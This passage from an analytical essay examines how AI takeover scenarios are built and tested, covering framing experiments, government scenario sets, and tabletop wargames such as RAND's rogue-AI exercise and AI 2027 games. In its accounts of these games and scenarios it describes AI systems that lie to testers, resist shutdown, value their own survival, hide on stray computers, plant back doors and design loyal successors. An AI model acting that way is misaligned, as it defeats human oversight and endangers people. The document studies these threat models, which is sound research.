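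Braunreiter and colleagues found many of their interviewees through an industry association's list of people interested in energy scenarios, so the average utility manager probably reads even fewer scenarios than they do. Swiss electricity is also very different from AI policy. But if officials behave at all like these managers, few will check which of the 100 or more people who commented on *AI 2027* were experts, and more will notice whether a scenario comes from a government office or from a small nonprofit they have never heard of.

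### Testing "plausible" against "surprising"

Derbyshire and colleagues tested whether the word "plausible" stretches people's thinking at stage 4. They recruited 264 native English speakers with university degrees through the online research platform Prolific, paid them £3 each, and gave them brief training in scenario planning.

Each participant considered two subjects, Covid-19 deaths in England and UK house prices. For each, they saw a diagram of the driving forces and a recent figure (2,989 deaths in August 2021 and a median house price of £264,244 that month). One diagram was simple and the other complex. Participants then gave a high and a low value for a date in 2022. They were asked for "surprising", "plausible" or "probable" values, each in a third of the design.

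The table shows the average gap between the high and low values.

| Word in the question | Covid deaths, simple diagram | Covid deaths, complex diagram | House price, simple diagram | House price, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | 39,935 | 10,120 | £174,251 | £212,619 |
| Plausible | 4,032 | 10,739 | £100,123 | £82,857 |
| Probable | 5,123 | 5,172 | £66,413 | £85,378 |

In the house-price results, "surprising" produced a gap roughly twice as wide as "plausible" did. The Covid results are much less clear. With the complex diagram, "plausible" produced a slightly wider gap than "surprising". With the simple diagram, answers in the "surprising" group varied so much (a standard deviation of 124,269) that a few enormous guesses probably account for much of the average. Overall, the complexity of the diagram made no reliable difference.

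The difference between "plausible" and "probable" is small and inconsistent. It was not statistically significant for Covid, but for house prices the gap was significantly wider under "plausible" (p = 0.039). Derbyshire and colleagues found that only the low house-price values went further from the starting figure under "plausible", while the high values showed no significant difference.

The p-values for these comparisons appear to come from one-sided tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction. That is defensible because Derbyshire and colleagues made their predictions first. Two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.08 for "plausible" against "probable" house prices and about 0.06 for "surprising" against "plausible" Covid deaths, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. They also chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have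 missed a small difference between "plausible" and "probable".

At the end, participants rated how well 11 statements, such as "likely to happen" and "follows from an understandable and compelling story", described the word they had been given. The "surprising" group rated the statements about plausibility and probability so similarly that the two sets formed a single cluster. In the other two groups, they formed separate clusters with some overlap. So people can tell the words apart when they think about their meanings, but the distinction had little effect on the numbers they gave.

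This doesn't show that asking for "surprising" numbers leads to better scenarios. People asked for a surprising number will naturally give a more extreme one, and the experiment measured the width of the ranges, not whether they contained what happened. The participants weren't specialists in epidemics or housing, and they worked alone for about 20 minutes, whereas a real exercise brings experts together for days. An epidemiologist might distinguish "plausible" from "probable" more sharply, or might know the history so well that both words lead to the same numbers.

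Still, asking reviewers for surprises takes little effort. A writer sharing a draft could ask them "What would surprise you here that could still happen?" as well as "Is this plausible?"

### When plausibility removes the important part

Decision-makers may dismiss a scenario that seems implausible, but a planner who includes only plausible scenarios may leave out the event that matters most. Chermack and colleagues describe an example from NASA that González and Heracleous studied.

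In 2005, the new director of NASA's Johnson Space Center asked for a twenty-year strategy. A team from outside the centre's leadership wrote scenarios that accounted for growing commercial and foreign space programmes. Many of the leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006, they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, in which the centre kept its dominant position. The private company SpaceX has carried NASA astronauts into orbit since 2020.

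Although the work was rejected, its idea that the centre could connect NASA with commercial and foreign partners spread during and after the retreat, and eventually led to partnerships and a new chief technologist post. Leaders who call a scenario unrealistic may therefore still remember it when circumstances change.

People tell this story because commercial spaceflight succeeded. Managers have presumably rejected plenty of strange scenarios that never came true, but those make less interesting case studies. The fact that people laugh at a particular AI scenario is therefore a poor argument for it.

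Planners also censor themselves before anyone objects. MIT Sloan Management Review describes a project on electric trucks at a large American transport company, where the senior managers in the group had lively discussions but were reluctant to show their scenarios to the top executives. One engineer worried that the scenarios "may come across as fiction rather than solid future planning", because engineers learn to argue from evidence and data. If the group had dropped its strangest ideas for that reason, the executives would not have known.

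Wack thought that surprise-free futures rarely come true, but he included one in his sets of scenarios because managers who see only unfamiliar futures will feel threatened and may reject the whole set. A writer on AI risk could likewise pair a takeover scenario with one in which AI progress is slow and regulation works, and show what would have to happen for each to come true. Readers could then compare the takeover with a more familiar future.

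### Whether scenarios change people's judgment

Experiments on scenario exercises usually measure how certain people are. Schoemaker (1993) and Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked participants to estimate a future value and give a range they were 90% sure would contain it, both before and after a simulated scenario exercise. The researchers took a wider range as a sign that people felt more uncertain.

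This is a reasonable test of whether scenarios can shake people's confidence, but not of whether scenarios make their judgments more accurate. A wider range is an improvement if people are too sure of themselves, but they can also widen it too far. Tetlock's experts became less accurate after imagining many futures. Neither result would show that a person had come to believe a particular story.

Some evidence also comes from specialists. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that senior transport experts at first strongly favoured starting large infrastructure projects immediately. After considering four scenarios for the future of freight, they preferred to set aside money for particular regions and build some of the large projects in stages. This is more relevant to anyone writing about AI than a change in students' estimates, because these experts were giving advice in their own field.

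Flexible plans become more attractive once someone accepts that several quite different futures are possible, so the freight experts didn't have to think any one scenario was likely. An official might likewise fund a way to shut down a dangerous AI model without expecting to use it. Nobody will know for decades whether the freight experts' second recommendation was better than their first.

Outside experiments, results are mixed. A chemical company that Schoemaker and Phadnis call Alchemy tested its supply-chain strategy against four scenarios in about 2011. By mid-2014, projects that suited most scenarios had gone ahead smoothly, and the company was suspending those that suited only one. But at a water company in a large American city, most operational managers didn't know what to do with the scenarios they received. When someone proposed another exercise ten years later, few people wanted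 to take part.

Making scenarios compulsory doesn't guarantee that anyone uses them. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study by Wade and others of the climate scenarios that 24 large Australian companies reported. Many companies treated the work as a formality, and only some could point to a definite change in their investments, business or handling of risk.

### The British government's AI scenarios

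Governments now use these methods for AI. In June 2026, Britain's Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which contains five scenarios that departments can use to test their policies.

The office built its first set in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. It chose five major uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how safe it is, and defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for each. This gave 32 combinations. After removing those that seemed implausible or incoherent, it had 13 left, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition uses the same basic framework but adds job losses as a sixth uncertainty, along with new evidence and completely rewritten stories.

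| Scenario | What happens by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI progress slows, people limit what AI may do alone, and most harms stay contained. |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows, but freely available models nearly match the best private ones, and misuse spreads. |
| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, but people stay involved in most tasks and the economy booms. |
| Transformation Economy | AI is generally safe but displaces large numbers of office workers, and most of the profits go abroad. |
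| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work, and has hidden goals and significant control over critical systems. |

*Take-Off* resembles *AI 2027* in many ways. The United States leads China narrowly, and their race takes priority over safety. During training, the AI systems accidentally acquire goals of resisting control and gaining influence, and they can work together to pursue them. The scenario stops short of a completed takeover. But a government office published it, and Britain's chief scientific adviser wrote the foreword. If British officials choose scenarios as the Swiss managers did, this official backing will help persuade them to consider *Take-Off*.

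The Government Office for Science deliberately left new British policy responses out of its five scenarios so that departments could try out their own. A reader who mistook the Take-Off scenario for a forecast could fairly object that any government would act if AI systems were gaining control of critical infrastructure. The omission is useful for testing policy, but it also means that the scenarios provide very little evidence of how well officials would respond.

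The office doesn't say how likely its scenarios are. It says scenarios help people distinguish possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures, but Derbyshire's graduates gave fairly similar numbers for plausible and probable ones. Some readers will probably assume that five scenarios of similar length are about equally likely. A department can test a policy against Take-Off without knowing how likely that scenario is, but it will need at least a rough estimate to decide how much to spend preparing for it.

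### How the Centre for Future Generations filtered its futures

The Centre for Future Generations used a similar method for its AI scenarios. It started with 25 conditions and kept nine that seemed important for decisions and reasonably independent of one another. Each could be answered yes or no, which gave 512 combinations as the starting point for the scenarios. For example, it dropped a massive public backlash against AI as a separate condition, because it expected a backlash to matter mainly through its effects on AI development and the chance of an international agreement.

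The team looked for pairs and triplets of conditions that were inconsistent with each other, rather than assessing all 512 futures one at a time. Ruling out one pair of values for two of the nine conditions removes a quarter of the combinations, or 128 of the 512.

One such judgment was that the United States and China would not enter an all-out AI arms race unless AI could already greatly speed up AI research. The team thought that without this speedup, AI probably wouldn't become a high enough national security priority. That is plausible, but governments sometimes race towards a technology because they fear what it might do later. The United States started the Manhattan Project before anyone had produced a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. If the team is wrong, readers can't discover the mistake from the finished set, because it has no scenario in which an arms race starts without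 the speedup.

The centre acknowledges that people disagree about what is plausible, and asked 20 outside experts for comments. Their comments changed at least one important part of the story. The first draft assumed an arms race would lead to open conflict, but some of the feedback suggested that the rivals might act more cautiously and stay divided for years, so the final version has both endings.

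The experts the centre consulted included Kokotajlo and Lifland from the AI Futures Project. The centre also drew on an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo and on *AI 2027*'s estimates of computing power. Consulting them was sensible, since they know the subject well. But when two sets of scenarios agree that something is plausible, readers should check whether the same people helped with both.

Like the British office, the centre considered giving likelihoods but decided against it. It wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead to it, instead of focusing on whichever looked most probable.

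### Leaving out the galaxies

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement between America and China, ends with superintelligent AI helping governments decide what humanity should do in space. The team moved this part out of the main text and into an epilogue and a supplement on governing space. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explains that they worried Washington policymakers would be "weirded out" by details such as which kind of auction should decide who gets how many galaxies.

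Moving strange, distant events out of the main text seems reasonable. An official deciding whether to support inspections of data centres in 2029 doesn't need to know how anyone will divide up galaxies after 2040, and readers who care can look it up. It would be much harder to justify moving a strange event that causes the later ones. If a takeover depends on an AI inventing a new kind of weapon, leaving the weapon out of the main text would make the scenario easier to believe only by hiding the part that most needs defending.

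The team also made smaller changes to the wording for its audience. These affect how readers feel about the plan but not what happens in it. In an earlier draft, Alexander called the plan's middle course on the speed of AI progress the "Golden Path", but colleagues removed the phrase. They also warned him against the term "UBI" (universal basic income), so the plan's payments to every citizen became a "citizen's dividend".

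In the story, the AIs start advancing rapidly to superintelligence soon after people hand them part of the government's authority in 2040. Alexander says this timing is "just for narrative flow", and that people should give the AIs until 2100 if they want that long to be sure the advance is safe. A policymaker who reads only the story could easily take the quick timetable as part of the recommendation.

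The main plan is strange even without the galaxies. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs share human values, they give the AIs the final say over nuclear weapons so that no human leader can launch the weapons for no reason. A defence official may find this harder to accept than an auction of galaxies, but the team couldn't move it to a supplement without changing the plan.

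## Checking the decisions by having people play the roles

A writer who wants to know whether a defence official would let an AI control nuclear weapons can have a real official play the role in a tabletop exercise. The official then has to choose before learning which choice the plot depends on. An official who is shown the finished scene already knows what the character does, and only has to say whether it's believable.

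Judith Pell's approval would be easy to test this way. A former regulator reads that the model lied to its testers, hears that a rival is launching on Friday, and has an hour to decide. If most players refuse, the scene needs a stronger reason for Pell to approve. If a few approve for a reason the writer hadn't thought of, the writer can use that reason in the scene.

### How to test a character

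Players should know the character's job or a similar one, but they should know only as much about the situation as the character does. A player who has heard that the story ends in a takeover will treat the report on the lying model as the most important document of the week, whereas Pell would come across it among many other documents.

Someone also has to decide what happens after each move. In the simplest exercises, the organisers write the next stage in advance and use it whatever the players choose. In others a facilitator decides, often by rolling dice when the outcome is uncertain. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports that some wargames use a separate group of referees, called a "white cell", in case players doubt the facilitator's fairness. A scenario writer has good reason to use separate referees too,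 because a referee who knows the plot will be tempted to rule that the minister overrules Pell.

A surprise is a choice or question that the plot doesn't account for. The person playing Pell might refuse, but might also ask for the raw test logs, ring a regulator abroad, or approve the model for only 30 days. Writers need to record their predictions before the role-play, because almost any choice seems natural afterwards.

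For the Pell story, the whole procedure might go like this:

1. The writer lists the decisions the plot depends on. Pell approves the model, her staff don't tell anyone outside, the company releases a model it knows has lied, and nobody with the power to switch it off does so in time.
2. For each decision, the writer prepares a short brief with only what the character knows at that moment. A few unrelated files help to hide which one matters.
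3. The writer predicts how many players out of ten will do what the plot needs.
4. People who have done similar work, and haven't seen the plot, play the part. They can propose any action and ask for any information.
5. A notetaker records what they chose, what they asked for, what they rejected and why.
6. Afterwards, the notetaker asks what would have changed their minds, and what the least careful person they ever worked with would have done.

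The last question asks about a former colleague because people playing Pell may do what they think a good regulator should do. They may be franker about a colleague than about themselves.

Suppose eight former regulators play Pell and all of them refuse. If one regulator in five would really approve, this would still happen about one time in six:

$$0.8^8 \approx 0.17$$

Eight refusals are strong evidence against a story in which nearly any regulator would have approved, but they don't rule out the scene. They also give the writer eight sets of objections that Pell has to overcome or ignore.

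Nobody seems to have published a test that used a scenario's own scenes and players who didn't know the plot. Organisers have designed most AI exercises to prepare officials or teach players, but some of what the players did is still useful to scenario writers.

### RAND's exercises with officials

RAND's "Day After" exercises put people in a simulated government meeting during an AI crisis. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the total in the hundreds. Girven says the exercises are meant to improve preparedness rather than to predict what will happen.

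*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, October 2025) describes four runs of one of these scenarios. Players took the roles of cabinet-level officials on the National Security Council's Principals Committee, which advises the American president, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each run lasted two hours, needed no preparation, and was set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

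In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread around the world, and are taking over factories. The agents' motives are unknown, and they don't communicate.

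In all four runs, players argued about who was behind the attack, because their preferred response depended on the answer. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly do both at once. Players also looked for steps that made sense either way, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

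The players often found they lacked the means to do what they wanted. They doubted that the government could shut down large numbers of connected machines, and didn't know which infrastructure to unplug first. In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the AI but was unsure how. Suggestions ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. In one run, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the phone and internet networks they needed to coordinate a response.

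Two groups couldn't agree on what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians might have to help by destroying dangerous machines. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

A cabinet that immediately blames the AI would look odd next to these four groups. A writer could more believably show the cabinet wasting a vital week preparing to confront China. Its members wouldn't have to be stupid to do this, since their response would be sensible if China were the enemy.

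The exercises are much weaker evidence about who would win. Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI, but mainly because the AI had already spread so widely in the scenario. The organisers wrote both turns beforehand, so good decisions in the first couldn't prevent the events of the second.

Role-playing exercises are also a limited check on low-competence scenarios. They can show officials making a bad choice, but will hardly ever show them failing to read a report or hold a meeting, because the organisers have already cleared two hours in the players' diaries, given them the intelligence reports and told them that this is a crisis.

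### Other exercises in the series

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which the danger is less obvious. China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has already reached what it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

Players in this exercise disagreed about what to fear, whereas in the rogue AI exercise they had disagreed about who had attacked. Those more worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought that whoever reached AGI first would gain a lasting advantage also wanted to bypass the government's usual procedures.

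This gives some support to the scene in *AI 2027* where committee members see the same evidence about Agent-4 and split 6–4. It supports only the division, not any particular vote, because Predd and colleagues' summary doesn't include how many players took each side.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise closest to the Pell scene. At each of the sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the players' own government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer.

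One of the dominant issues in all three sessions was that acting against the developer meant admitting a failure and turning against a national asset. The officials had no reliable way to assess the model themselves, so they depended on what the developer told them. They also spent time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis when they could have been responding.

A writer could give Pell the same conflict of interest. If her government owns part of the company, her decision to approve its model is easier to understand, even without a rival's launch on Friday. The sessions show that real officials take this conflict seriously when it's present, but not how often it arises, because the organisers built it into the exercise.

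### Intelligence Rising

In *Intelligence Rising*, a game about a race to build very powerful AI, players' choices change what happens next. Two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. Every team divides its research effort and takes up to two other actions, which can be almost anything and can be secret. The facilitator then works out all the results at once, using dice for many of them.

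Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. They found 12 recurring patterns, several of which would suit a takeover scenario:

- Companies urged governments to take safety seriously but often neglected it themselves.
- Teams spied on each other and stole AI models or research secrets.
- In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or build the most powerful AI together, somebody commonly broke the agreement.
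- When one side was about to win, the other sometimes attacked to stop it.

At the last step of almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most powerful AI a chance to delay because of safety concerns. No team took it, although many of these players already worried about AI safety and some had spent the game talking about it.

This counts against the criticism that no company would deploy a system it had serious doubts about. But the game gives teams victory conditions and ends soon afterwards, so a team that delays on the last turn gains nothing from being careful, while a real company would still exist the following year. Some teams paused AI development earlier in the game, which often led to better outcomes. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model, although far less was at stake than at the end of a game.

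The rules shaped other results even more. Governments in the game were usually slow and reacted to problems after they appeared. The designers had deliberately made companies race ahead and cause trouble unless governments acted early. They had also made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, though that pace later turned out to be more realistic than they had thought. Players could still have acted early and mostly didn't, but the game isn't independent evidence that governments are slow.

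The same three people helped design the game, ran it, decided the results of players' actions and wrote up what they had learned, as they acknowledge. They also relied partly on memory, because they had filled in their record form for only 17 of the 43 games.

The games are also weak evidence of how the Chinese government would behave. In the games it was generally consistent and at least as careful about safety as the American government, but this better reflects how Westerners interested in AI picture it. Most players came from Europe and the United States, and they were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. Even Americans found it hard to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

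### The AI Futures Project's games

Kokotajlo and colleagues report that hundreds of people took part in the AI Futures Project's exercises for *AI 2027*. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an announcement by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes the format of a session in Canada. The game starts in January 2028, when an American company has built an AI that can work like a remote employee. Players act as the US government, the company's leaders, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. Each turn lasts about half an hour and covers one to three months.

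The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world, rules on disputed actions, and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. One person who had played both the project's game and a shorter one wished they could trust the facilitator's responses to creative strategies, because the facilitator had time only for quick judgments in both games.

One player has to be the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing this role in a game with about a dozen people. Dice determined the AI's values, and it valued its own survival above doing right by humanity. Adler points out that an actual superintelligence would probably make better plans than he did. A human player may therefore make the AI too easy to beat, unless the facilitator compensates by letting the AI's weak plans succeed.

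Another participant has described two of these games. In the first, the American government was much more worried about AI and much more competent than the participant expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the competent and worried government, the other human players tried to behave as they expected their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

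According to the participant, China had too little to bargain with. America had more computing power and more influence abroad, and even Brazil was afraid to support China's proposal. The second game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy. Kokotajlo thought China could have pushed harder for a deal early on, and wanted to try again.

Two games aren't enough to show that a wise America could save the world but a wise China couldn't. The AI's goals, the facilitator's rulings and how boldly people played could all have affected the results. The participant also wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the games. The reasons for the outcomes are more useful than the outcomes themselves, because a writer can check whether Brazil would really be afraid to support China without trusting the rest of the game.

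*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a participant's account, describes a Washington game based on *AI 2027* in which well-known AI thinkers and current or former officials did almost everything a reader might ask of them and still lost. When the AI openly went rogue, they shut it down worldwide and unplugged the servers, but this took a few months. By then a very intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players had switched off every AI that might have helped them fight it.

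At the end of the role-play, the players largely agreed that the hidden AI would find a way to win. They had tested whether people would shut the AI down, but they settled by discussion whether a shutdown would work. Someone who doubts that a superintelligence on a few stray computers could defeat humanity therefore has no reason to change their mind.

Some of the surprises came from people playing the AI. In one of the project's games, all the AIs were misaligned, but they refused to build a superintelligence because they didn't think they could control it. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself. The refusal is only a human's guess at what an AI would do, but a writer who sees it should explain why the AI in the story is confident it can control its successor.

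A reader of *AI 2027* asked why Agent-4 doesn't hide a back door in the company's network or let a competitor steal a copy of the AI before the committee votes. One of the scenario's writers replied that nobody had tried this in the role-playing games, but that the players might have lacked imagination. If no player thinks of an action in an afternoon, that is weak evidence that an AI with months to plan wouldn't think of it.

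### Whether the players need to be officials

RAND invited a wide range of people because nobody knows what expertise an AI crisis will require. According to Smith and colleagues' figures, the four groups in the rogue AI exercise were very different.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former top officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
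| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Across all four runs, 17 of the 50 players had worked in government, including everyone in the fourth run but only one of the 12 people in the third. Comparing those two runs would have been interesting, but Smith and colleagues mostly combine the results and don't say whether officials chose differently from analysts. They also made small changes to the scenario between runs.

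Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that players with technical backgrounds often concentrated on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business focused more on governance or markets. This was their impression from running the games, and they didn't measure the difference. Neither group of researchers compared experts with non-experts on the same decision, so it's unclear how much a writer loses by asking analysts to play ministers.

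Former officials are probably still better test players for a scene like Pell's. They know which choices are legal, who would phone whom, and what happens to officials who anger the minister. But they may be too loyal to the institution to say how badly it can behave. Smith and colleagues asked players to represent the interests of their post but not to imitate anyone who had held it. That tests what a reasonable person in the job might do, which may be quite different from what the current holder would do.

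Players also face no real consequences for their decisions. Pell's predecessor lost the job over a delay, but someone playing Pell can refuse the minister without risking their own career. Players can also gamble with humanity's future without endangering anyone, as the teams that never delayed deployment may have done. This could make the characters seem either braver or more reckless than real people, so a writer can't correct for it by adjusting in only one direction.

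### AI models as players

Having an AI model play Pell eight hundred times is easier than finding eight former regulators, but research so far suggests that the model would often make her too sensible.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison here between human and simulated teams, though it is now old. In the study, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played through a fictional crisis between American and Chinese ships near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models then simulated teams in the same crisis. For 16 of the 21 possible actions, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the humans chose them. The same was true of only 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, although both are more capable models.

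The models simulated teams' discussions less well than their choices. When a model wrote out a team's debate, the simulated players showed what Lamparth and colleagues called "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the team did. A writer would have learned very little from those models about whether a committee would split 6–4.

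*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 exercise in which a university research centre had an AI play Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The AI followed a consistent strategy over five turns, combining armed coast guard ships with invented legal claims and staged news footage. Some of its moves divided the allies, as a good human opponent's would.

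But experts on Russia found it too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat, took no action out of anger or humiliation, and didn't consistently explain its choices. Wolfe blames this partly on the instructions, which penalised escalation and described Russia's institutions but not Vladimir Putin's personality. Wolfe also thinks such models tend towards reasonable, consensus-style answers because of the text they learn from.

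Both studies used models far behind the best ones available in late 2026, so neither shows how well today's models would imitate a frightened regulator. A newer model might play people much better. Better instructions might also help, but a writer who tells the model that Pell is careless and afraid of the minister has already decided most of what the test was supposed to reveal.

The Svalbard game suggests that it is safer to have AI models create the pressure and leave the decisions to people. A model could play the rival company, the minister's office and the newspapers, and keep sending Pell new problems while a former regulator decides what to do about them. It could also play the misaligned AI, a role no human has experience of either.

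## Whether scenarios have changed the minds of experts and officials

After playing the AI in a crisis simulation, Steven Adler wrote that the game had changed how he thinks about AI risk. Testimony like this is easy to find, but few studies have measured the effect. The ideal experiment would ask a few hundred AI experts what they believe, give half of them a takeover scenario and the other half something unrelated, and then ask them all again. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The closest is part of a small survey from February 2025, in which reading made almost no difference.

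### What separates worried experts from unworried ones

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. About one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

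The table shows how many agreed with four of Field's statements, followed by each group's average answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
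| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of these experts think both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. An expert who considers a takeover scenario overblown may still want someone to work on the problem.

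Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that someone can always switch off. People in the other expected advanced AI to act as an agent and develop a drive to preserve itself.

The first group also knew less about AI safety research. Of all the experts, 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract gives this 21% as the share who had "heard of" it, which understates the experts' familiarity.) Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

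So unfamiliarity could be part of the explanation, but probably a small part. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23. Squaring this gives the share of the variation in one answer that goes along with the other:

$$(-0.23)^2 \approx 0.05$$

The correlation explains 5% of the variation, and even that may not reflect the effect of knowledge, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. The ten or so safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge, knew the terms and were very worried. They alone could account for much of such a weak correlation.

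Field also gave each expert one of four short readings. One was an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid, emotional scenario set in the near future. The others were a sober summary of the alignment problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that was mostly about other technologies, and a WIRED article that didn't mention catastrophe. Concern about AI rose very slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. The experts reacted much the same way to all four readings, though they found Russell's the most convincing.

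Only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 for each. With groups that small, the study could reliably detect only a large difference between the effects of the scenario and the WIRED article. A five-minute excerpt is also a weak test of scenarios, which depend on absorbing the reader.

Field suspects that experts dismiss AI risk partly because public discussion gives them cartoonish versions of it, such as *The Terminator*. The survey didn't test this, and the written comments are only suggestive. One expert complained that a reading had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Two others objected to extrapolating from graphs. None of the comments Field selected called the people in a reading too foolish or too wise, although characters in an excerpt have few chances to be either.

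A more recent measurement also suggests that experts are harder to move than newcomers. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience at a Harvard event where Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes. Among the 89 people who answered both polls, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from broad ranges, so the median could only move in big jumps. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer.

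Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Two people are too few to show that the event backfired with experts. The audience had also chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and one of the two people reporting the results was the speaker. Soares's book contains a takeover story, but the talk summarized the argument, so the poll can't show how the story would have affected the audience.

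### Four months of argument, and then eight weeks

Perhaps experts need more time. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, gave them four months. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 people forecast threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events over a year or two. They worked through four stages and earned rewards both for accuracy and for giving reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

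Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reported that the experts and superforecasters did not converge, though the organisers had expected them to learn from each other and do so. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts recommended by the project's funder and the effective altruism community. Nine of the 11 "sceptics" were superforecasters. The exercise was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, describes it.

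Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They read, argued online and talked on video calls. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. These were their median estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100:

| Group | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
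| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap between the two sides' estimates shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because concerned participants lowered theirs. It isn't clear that the debate caused this, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4 that March.

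The participants then looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. Such an AI resembles those in takeover scenarios, but the two sides expected to keep disagreeing even if testers found one.

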